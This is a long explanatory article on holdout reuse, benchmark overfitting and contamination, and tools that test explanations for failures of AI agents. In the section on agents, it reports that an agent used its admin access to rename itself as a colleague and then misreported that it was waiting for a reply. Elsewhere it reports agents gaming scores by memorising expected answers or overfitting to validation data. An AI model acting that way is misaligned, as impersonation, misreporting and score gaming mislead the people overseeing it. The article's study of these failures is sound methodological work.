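| About foreign currency and wrong | 2% | 1% | 1.8 points | 2% | 4 |

Dividing the first answer by 40% gives an error rate of 20.5% on long messages, close to the overall rate. The analyst correctly drops the idea, which had looked good only because the error rate on long training messages was 30%.

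The second answer is badly misleading. Dividing 2% by 5% gives an error rate of 40% on messages about foreign currency, but the rate in the holdout is only 20%. Thresholdout did not flag the difference because it was only one percentage point when averaged over all messages. The answer meets Thresholdout's guarantee, since 2% is close to 1%, but that guarantee is of little use for a small slice. Running Thresholdout on the slice alone would avoid this problem, but would shrink the holdout to the size of the slice.

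The method also needs a lot of data. Taken literally, the theorem requires about 5.7 million held-out examples to answer 20 questions to within 10 points, with a budget of five and a 5% risk. A simple counting argument requires about 8,800, even if the analyst sees exact error rates. Thresholdout does better only with many thousands of questions, because the number it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them use up budget.

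Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use. In their experiment, they set a threshold of 4 points and added less noise than the proof requires. Thresholdout's estimate of the random classifier's accuracy was within about 4 points of the true value. When they made 20 attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

### Revealing only pass or fail

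Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout is simpler. The analyst explores one part of the data without restriction, then submits a hypothesis and a test for it. The analyst learns only whether the hypothesis passed on the other part, not its p-value or error rate, and the method adds no noise. The analyst may revise the hypothesis and try again, but must stop once a set number of hypotheses have passed.

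If the analyst submits up to *s* hypotheses and stops after *k* passes, and each test has a probability of at most *p* of passing a false hypothesis, the chance of any false discovery is at most *s*^*k* × *p*. For 20 hypotheses and one pass, a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025 is enough, the same as for a list fixed in advance. For three passes, the formula gives a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 8,000. Counting the possible questions exactly, as in the table above, allows a less strict threshold of 0.05 ÷ 1,350.

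Thresholdout uses up some of its budget whenever a pattern in the training data fails to appear in the holdout, so testing false ideas drains it. The Generic Holdout can reject false ideas up to the limit *s*, but has to stop after a few true ones. About half of the hypotheses in the object-detection study were wrong, and a developer testing ideas like those could soon exhaust Thresholdout's budget. The Generic Holdout would suit a team that wants one or two confirmed causes to work on next.

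Its drawback is that "fail" can mean that a feature makes no difference, that it makes slightly less difference than the test required, or that the slice was too small to tell. An analyst who learns only "fail" may abandon a real cause. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small holdout to calculate p-values for hypotheses that pass, but this does not help with hypotheses that fail.

They also describe a thought experiment that may be more practical for error analysis than the method itself. The analyst pretends that each idea has just failed, thinks of the next, and repeats this until the list is complete, then tests the whole list at once. This gives the same protection as stopping at the first pass. They consider it infeasible when each hypothesis takes a lot of work, as in physics. But someone who has just read 100 errors can often write down 20 suspicions in an hour, and can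 then see the exact result for each.

### What reading does to the count

Both methods assume the examples are independent draws from the population that matters, and that the analyst learns about the holdout only through the permitted answers. Error analysis often violates the second assumption, because people read the examples. Suppose each message the analyst reads could suggest any of 1,000 next ideas, which is probably an underestimate. After 20 messages there are 10⁶⁰ possible hypotheses, and the margin for 1,000 examples is 27 points, as wide as if the analyst had seen exact error rates.

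In an extreme example from Nakkiran and Błasiok, someone collects data on 20 people and then proposes that at least 99% of all people have one of those 20 people's names. Everyone in the data fits the hypothesis. An error rule with enough exceptions and special phrases can do nearly the same thing by listing the failures the analyst remembers.

A team can limit the possible rules instead of limiting what the analyst sees. Dwork and colleagues point out that if the sample is large enough for every hypothesis in a limited class, it doesn't matter how the analyst chooses among them. Suppose the team decides beforehand that a rule may contain only one or two words from a list of 500. That allows 125,250 rules, and the margin for a slice of 1,000 messages is about 8.8 points, even if the analyst has read every message. This holds only if the analyst doesn't add a word to the list because of something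 in those messages.

Software agents that try to improve models have the same problem. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a failure report that showed agents the expected answers for individual recordings, which meant the agents could improve their score by memorising those answers. For the next study, the researchers removed the answers from the report and scored the final solutions on recordings the agents had not used.

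In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) compared different kinds of access more directly. Their Claude-based agents developed models for eight tasks. Agents that learned only whether each new model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. But agents overfitted when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Since the instruction changed along with the access, the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would overfit merely from seeing the examples.

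### How much overfitting people have found

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for overfitting to two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedures to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

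Later models tended to lose less accuracy on the new test sets than older ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that reuse of the old test sets caused the drops. If reuse had been the cause, later models should have lost the most, because their developers had had more time to adapt to the old images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

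Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They built three new versions of the ImageNet test set that differed in how readily crowdworkers had matched the images to their labels. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 12 points lower on one version, 3 points lower on another and 2 points higher on the third. The researchers could not rule out that reuse of the original had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

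The competition site Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it splits each test set into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 of these competitions and found little overfitting, usually less than one point of accuracy even among the top submissions. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions (35,247) had about 249,000 public test examples, and its public and private scores agreed closely. The counting argument would have allowed a gap of more than 90 points, so its worst-case margin is a poor predictor of overfitting in practice.

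The exceptions mostly had test sets that were very small or whose parts were not comparable. One public test set contained only 90 examples. Another competition had about 4,000 test examples, but they all came from brain recordings of seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Bertran and colleagues suggest why so little overfitting occurs. They summarised their agents' best strategies in 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave each summary to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation data. The fresh agents largely reproduced the results. A strategy that can be described so briefly, such as a choice of network and training schedule, can contain little information about the quirks of the validation set. When the original agents had deliberately overfitted, fresh agents working from the summaries did not reproduce their advantage.

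Choosing the luckiest of many similar results remains a problem. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents entered past Kaggle competitions. Choosing each final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gain overstates the harm from reuse, because choosing by test score also rewards luck on the test set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave their own agents a fixed data split, hid the labels and used separate data for the final choice. Their agents kept improving from 24 to 72 hours, and they concluded that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation rather than from memorising data.

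### Language-model benchmarks

Recent evidence on language models is less reassuring, but much of it concerns test questions that appeared in training data, not the reuse of scores. In an extreme demonstration, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained small models on public test sets. One scored 95.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the best model on the public leaderboard scored 80.9%.

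*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes tuning a model towards a benchmark from training it on the test items. To look for the first, the researchers tested models on 89 coding tasks and on versions with small changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be because the changes made the tasks harder.

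To check for leaked items, the researchers let four base models (models not yet trained as assistants) keep writing after they had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, with the reference solutions. The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced item as wrong.

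| Model | Original average | With leaked items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The leading model fell to last place. The new scores probably overcorrect for the leaks the researchers found, because a model could have solved some of those problems without having seen them. The researchers may also have missed some leaks, since a model can remember an item without writing it out word for word.

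These studies suggest that what people or models see of a test matters more than how often they use it. Thousands of scores from a large test set did little harm on Kaggle, but access to the items themselves, which anyone who reads errors has, could raise results by ten points or more.

### Why slices are less safe than overall scores

The mild overfitting on Kaggle and ImageNet was in overall scores on large test sets, but a hypothesis about a slice usually depends on far fewer examples. As with iSEA's rules, the worst of many small slices will look worse than it is, even when the overall error rate is accurate. Other slices will look better than they are, so the overall score won't show the problem.

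An analyst choosing among slices also has more options than a competitor choosing among models. Recht and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models shared many of their errors, which leaves fewer ways for one model to score well by chance. Slices can differ much more, and an analyst can describe thousands of them. A competitor has to train a model to exploit a chance pattern in the test set, while an analyst only has to think of a description that fits it.

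People also use the results differently. A leaderboard is still useful if every score is two points too high, because the order stays the same. A team that collects data for a slice needs to know whether the gap is real. If the gap mostly disappears on new data, as one of Repantis and colleagues' differences did, the team could spend months on the wrong feature without visibly changing the model's overall accuracy.

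Asking fewer questions helps only a little with rare kinds of input. Even a single question fixed in advance needs about 180 examples of the rare kind for a guaranteed margin of 10 points, so a team with 50 will usually have to collect more before it can answer the question.

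## AI agents: testing explanations across thousands of pages of traces

Most of the models described so far give one answer to one input. AI agents run for much longer, so the mistake that causes a failure can come long before anyone notices a problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, which had administrator access to the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the end of the trace would probably conclude that the agent waits too long.

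This kind of delay seems common. Wang and colleagues used a language model to read failed runs in full and record where each error began. In 88 runs from one collection, the median error began 18% of the way through the run, and its visible effect came much later.

Length is another obstacle, since a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens. At 20,000 tokens each, 250 traces would fill about 7,500 pages. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, point out that developers who read only a few traces miss patterns that appear only across many runs. One example would be a check that appears in successful runs but not in failed ones.

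### Scouts and Investigators

Insights Generator, a system from the company Scale AI, divides the reading among many language-model agents with different instructions. It works roughly like this:

1. The user supplies the traces and a question, such as how failed runs differ from successful ones.
2. Several agents called Scouts each explore a sample, typically of 50 to 200 traces. They propose hypotheses, with quotations and a rough estimate of how common each pattern is.
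3. A coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, picks the most promising hypotheses and gives each one to an agent called an Investigator.
4. The Investigator turns the hypothesis into questions that a smaller model can answer for each trace, such as whether the agent checked its result. The answers become columns in a table with one row per trace, and the Investigator writes code to compare groups of runs.
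5. The Investigator returns a verdict of "confirmed", "refuted" or "inconclusive", with a count, quoted examples and at most one suggested fix.
6. The Orchestrator either starts another round or writes a report from the confirmed findings. A person reads the report and decides what to change.

An analysis cost about $44 and took 48 minutes on average for two of the study's benchmarks. It cost about $174 for the longest traces.

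Earlier systems had already separated proposing explanations from checking them. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced D5, a system that describes how two collections of text differ. One language model proposes descriptions from samples, and another estimates how much more often each description fits one collection than the other. On artificial collections with a known difference, the best version found the right description 27% of the time with this check and 8% without it. *VibeCheck* (2024) applies a similar method to differences in style between language models. It proposes traits over three rounds, using 20 examples in each, and scores the top ten on held-out prompts. Docent, which the research organisation Transluce introduced in 2025, uses language models to summarise, group and search agent traces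 for people to review.

### What "confirmed" means

An Investigator's count covers successful runs as well as failed ones, which makes it better evidence than a pattern someone noticed in a few failures. But the count includes the traces that suggested the hypothesis. The collections in the study contained 236 to 296 traces, so one Scout's sample could include most of them.

Suppose a Scout reads 200 of 250 traces, and in those, runs with a web search happen to fail 20 percentage points more often than the others. If the remaining 50 traces show no difference, the difference over all 250 is still about 16 points. If half the runs used web search and half failed, the p-value would be about 0.01, and the Investigator could easily confirm a pattern that was due to chance. If the Scout had read only 50 traces and found the same 20-point difference, the difference over all 250 would be about 4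 points.

The instructions also let the Investigator work on a large subset instead of the whole collection, and choose how to define the pattern after looking at traces. EvalRx, by contrast, fixes the rule and the statistical test beforehand. Several Scouts propose hypotheses in each round, and Manglik and colleagues describe no correction for the number of hypotheses tested. They also do not report how many hypotheses the Investigators refuted, so the study does not show how often the Scouts were wrong.

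Another weakness is that a language model identifies the matching traces. Suppose a pattern occurs in 30% of failed runs and 30% of successful ones. Among the runs without the pattern, the model wrongly reports it in 20% of the failed ones, because they look suspicious, but in only 5% of the successful ones. It would count the pattern in 44% of failures and 33.5% of successes. As with the borderline answers in the earlier example, more data would not remove this false difference, but a person could detect it by labelling some traces without knowing which runs had failed.

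Results from D5 suggest how much these weaknesses could matter. Zhong and colleagues split each collection in half. D5 proposed and checked its descriptions on one half, and paid workers judged some of them on samples from the other. In each of five published examples, the model estimated a larger difference than the workers did. One example involved two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. According to D5's description, the inputs that only one of them got wrong were more often informal in tone. D5 estimated a difference of 24 points, but the workers' judgements gave 8. Proposing and checking descriptions on the same data could explain the gap, as could the model's judgements.

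Zhong and colleagues had the workers check 21 descriptions, chosen partly because the researchers expected them to pass. Thirteen passed after a correction for multiple comparisons. The other eight may still be true, since each test used fewer than 200 samples. Insights Generator could adopt the same split by having Scouts read some of the traces and Investigators count only in the rest.

### A finding that can hardly fail

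Manglik and colleagues give an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Among 112 runs that used Python and got the answer wrong, the system found "silent computation failures" in 94 (84%). In these runs, the code executed without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model.

This figure is a share of errors. A run that fits the description is almost certain to produce a wrong answer, so comparing error rates would reveal little, as with the BiDAF query that selected only wrong answers. Manglik and colleagues recomputed the 112 from recorded results, but could not verify the 94 this way because it depends on a judgement about each run.

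The same finding includes a more useful claim, that the agent missed the mistake in all 19 runs where it cross-checked its work. That could be a reason to change how the agent checks its answers. But if all 19 runs failed, the count would leave out most cases where a check worked, because catching the mistake would often have made the run succeed.

Another finding is easier to test. In one round on SpreadsheetBench, where agents edit Excel workbooks, the system linked 84% of failures to formulas that the agent had written into cells but that had never been calculated. A developer could test this suspected cause without rerunning the agent by recalculating the failed workbooks in a spreadsheet program and grading them again.

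### Did the reports help engineers?

Manglik and colleagues ran a randomised study with professional software engineers who build AI agents. Each engineer received a report and tried to improve an agent's scaffold, meaning the instructions, tools and control code around the model. One group received reports from Insights Generator, and the other received reports from a rival system that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with several subagents. The engineers didn't know which system had written their report. They had 90 minutes for SpreadsheetBench and two hours for APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks in law, banking and consulting. The researchers then scored each scaffold on tasks the engineers had not seen.

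| | SpreadsheetBench | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers per group | 6 | 8 |
| Unmodified scaffold | 27.0% | 19.44% |
| With the rival's report | 43.2% | 18.40% |
| With the Insights Generator report | 57.4% | 20.49% |
| Difference between the groups | 14.2 points (p = 0.016) | 2.1 points (p = 0.053) |

The SpreadsheetBench result is fairly strong for such a small study. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.6 to 24.8 points, and the difference remained statistically significant when the researchers left out any one engineer.

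But everyone in a group read the same report, so the study compares two reports, and another pair from the same systems might have given a different result. The rival system also divided its work between scouts and investigators, but it lacked the shared table of traces and the tools for filling it. The comparison therefore does not show whether testing hypotheses is better than not testing them.

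No group worked without a report, so it is also unclear how much of the 30-point gain over the unmodified scaffold came from the report. In a related experiment, a coding agent with neither traces nor a report raised the SpreadsheetBench pass rate from 41% to 80% in one round. Its next change, based on a guess, lowered the pass rate to 58%. The coding agent had told the spreadsheet agent to write its best estimate whenever it was unsure, instead of leaving a cell empty, but some cells were supposed to be empty.

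The APEX-Agents result is much weaker. The 2.1-point difference is three tasks out of 144, and the 19.44% baseline came from a single run. When Manglik and colleagues ran the unmodified scaffold five times on the same tasks for another experiment, it averaged 21.4%. If the grading was the same, neither group improved on that average.

### What experts thought of single findings

Twelve experts also rated all 23 findings from one report by each system, without knowing which system produced each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.25 for Insights Generator and 4.22 for the rival. Insights Generator scored slightly higher for depth and the rival slightly higher for correctness, but no difference was statistically significant.

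The experts hardly agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Averaging over 12 people makes the ratings more reliable, but a team usually has one or two people reading a report. If experts disagree this much about findings they have time to check, a single reader's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

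Manglik and colleagues therefore give more weight to how well the modified scaffolds performed. This is a reasonable way to decide which report is more useful. But as with the retrained eyeglass detector, an overall improvement does not confirm each diagnosis behind it, because the engineers may have fixed problems that were not in the report.

Language models are not a reliable substitute for the experts. A model that read up to three of the traces cited for each finding rejected 7 of the 35 findings in four Insights Generator reports on APEX-Agents. Two of those reports came from low-budget runs without Investigators. When the researchers deleted the rejected findings, the models that compared whole reports chose the original in 13 of 16 comparisons. They apparently favored reports with more findings, even when the evidence did not support some of them.

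### When a coding agent reads the report

Manglik and colleagues also replaced the engineers with a coding agent that revised the scaffold over several rounds, with new traces and a new report each time. The table shows how many of the 144 APEX-Agents tasks were solved. The researchers could pick the round that did best on separate validation tasks, which is the fair choice, or the round that did best on the test itself.

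| What the coding agent received | Round chosen on validation tasks | Best round on the test | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator report | 28 | 42 | 7 |
| Rival's report | 23 | 32 | 4 |
| Raw traces, no report | 39 | 39 | 2 |
| Neither | 35 | 35 | 3 |
| Unmodified scaffold, average of five runs | 30.8 | 30.8 | – |

The highest score, 42, is the best of seven attempts, chosen using the test results. When attempts are chosen by validation score, which is fairer, the coding agent did better with the raw traces than with any report. But all of these rankings are uncertain, because validation scores predicted test scores poorly and every row except the unmodified scaffold comes from a single trial. On SpreadsheetBench, where validation scores predicted test scores well, Insights Generator's reports tied for the best result in one trial and gave the best result in the other.

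A comparison of spending limits bears more directly on whether testing helps. When the researchers limited spending to $10 or $25 a round, the money ran out before the system could start any Investigators, so the reports contained only untested findings. In the rounds chosen on validation, the coding agent then solved 33 tasks with the $10 limit and 27 with the $25 limit. It solved 28 when spending was unlimited and about 12 Investigators worked in each round. These results are too noisy to show that testing is useless, but they give no clear evidence that confirmed findings led to better repairs than unconfirmed ones.

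### Replaying a run with one step changed

A developer can run a counterfactual test on an agent by returning to the suspected step, changing it and letting the agent continue. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated this for teams of agents in which an orchestrator instructs the others.

DoVer first divides a failed run into trials, each beginning when the orchestrator makes a new plan. For each trial, a language model names a suspected mistake and rewrites the plan or instruction at that point. The system restores the saved state from just before the step, inserts the new text and runs the agents three times. The results determine the verdict:

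- "Validated" means that at least two of the three runs succeed.
- "Partially validated" means that fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the new instruction and get measurably closer to the solution.
- "Refuted" means that in at least two runs the agents carry out the instruction without getting measurably closer.
- "Inconclusive" covers everything else, most often because the agents did not follow the instruction.

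Ma and colleagues applied this to failures on two benchmarks of questions that require searching the web and using tools.

| Tasks | Hypotheses | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| All | 234 | 49 | 16 | 46 | 123 |

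Tests refuted 46 (41%) of the 111 hypotheses that received a definite verdict. The hypotheses came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better. One refuted hypothesis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so changed nothing.

The many inconclusive cases were also useful. In some, the browsing agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files. After the researchers added these abilities, DoVer could repair three of the runs.

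### What a changed outcome shows

When an edited run succeeds, the edit may have been enough to fix the run from that point on, but the original step may not have been the only cause of the failure, or even a mistake. A new instruction can include a hint that makes up for an error elsewhere. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failed task, so there may be no single right answer to which step caused the failure.

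The run might also have succeeded without the edit, because agents vary from one run to the next and DoVer starts only from failures. If an unedited continuation had a 30% chance of success, DoVer would "validate" a useless edit 22% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would do so 3% of the time. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that revise the work after the final answer, neither of which repaired any run. The right control would have been unedited replays from the same step, but their main experiments did not include them.

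A test can also refute a true hypothesis. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of 95 failed runs. If either fault alone is enough to make a run fail, the run will still fail after only one is corrected, so DoVer could test each hypothesis separately and refute both. Testing the two edits together would reveal this.

Replay also requires the complete state of the run, including the browsing history, but ordinary logs often contain only the messages. And it tests one run at a time. A team could use both methods by finding a pattern across many traces, then replaying perhaps 20 of the matching failures with and without the edit.

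### A crash that the labels missed

People also make causal claims about agents, and researchers often treat people's labels as the right answers. Who&When is a public collection of 184 failed runs in which annotators named the agent responsible and the decisive step. A step is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, and the annotators judged this counterfactual by reading the traces.

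Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of these runs and considered the labels uncertain in 14. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-4o named the labelled step in 44% of the runs with clear labels and 24% of the others, so some of its apparent mistakes may be faults in the labels.

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a more basic problem. 26 of the 58 runs that the collection calls hand-crafted (45%) ended because the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. For 21 of those 25, the labels attributed the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web browser. The researchers found the crashes by searching the raw text, so this result does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

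The crash may not have caused all 26 failures. Some runs had probably gone wrong already, and the annotators may have identified a real earlier mistake. Replaying each run from just before the crash, with the blocked request allowed or reworded, would help show which failures the crash caused. But a label that names an agent and a step cannot record a fault in the software around the agents. A method could score well on this collection by learning to attribute failures to the browser when a filter had stopped the run.

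Before proposing subtler causes, a developer should check how each run ended and search for error codes, timeouts and answers that no agent wrote. Systems that read many traces can also find such faults if their instructions allow it. In one SpreadsheetBench round, Insights Generator reported that the scaffold sometimes tried to run the model's prose as Python code.

Wang and colleagues' other results need more caution, because a language model did the annotation and they do not report checking its agreement with human annotators. The model placed the start of the error before the human-labelled step in 37 of 88 runs, at the same step in 40 and later in 11. An earlier start does not necessarily make the human label wrong, because the model and the human annotators were answering slightly different questions.

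### CLEAR and ProbeLLM

Some tools produce a list of failure patterns with much less testing. In Yehudai, Eden and colleagues' *CLEAR* (2025), a language model criticises each of a system's answers. The tool then groups the criticisms into recurring issues and counts the answers with each one. When the system was a model solving school mathematics problems, the tool reported calculation errors in 13.2% of answers and misunderstandings of the problem in 11.8%.

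These are counts of complaints, so the tool is best used as a source of hypotheses. It does not need correct answers, but unless the user supplies them for the judge to consult, a mistaken criticism counts as much as a sound one. An issue such as "logical errors" also describes what went wrong but not which inputs cause it. Twelve practitioners and researchers who tried the tool rated it 4.25 on average for saving time but 3.83 for trustworthiness, and some found the issues vague.

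*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by generating new test questions. The system explores new topics and writes variations on questions that the tested model got wrong, using web searches and Python to establish the right answers. It then groups similar failures. To describe each group, it gives a language model typical and borderline failures, each paired with a similar question that the tested model got right. This should help keep the description from being too broad, such as saying that the tested model fails on all calculations when it fails on only some.

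ProbeLLM uses the successes to help write the description but does not test the description afterwards. People rated the descriptions 4.27 out of 5 for faithfulness to the failures in the group, but the object-detection study found that a description can fit a group well without identifying a real weakness. The error rates also can't be used to estimate ordinary performance, because ProbeLLM searches for questions that the model will get wrong.

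| System | How it checks a proposed pattern | Are successes included? | Is the check separate from the examples that suggested the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Counts matching criticisms | No, except where the judge criticises a correct answer | No |
| ProbeLLM | Compares some failures with similar successes while writing the description | Yes, a few | No |
| Insights Generator | Counts matching traces and compares groups of runs | Yes | No, the traces overlap |
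| DoVer | Changes the suspected step and runs the agents again | No, it starts only from failed runs | New runs, but of the same task |

ProbeLLM already has most of what a stronger test would need. Given a description, its question generator could write 50 new questions that fit the description and 50 similar ones that do not, without trying to make either set difficult. If the model failed equally often on both sets, the description would be wrong or too broad.
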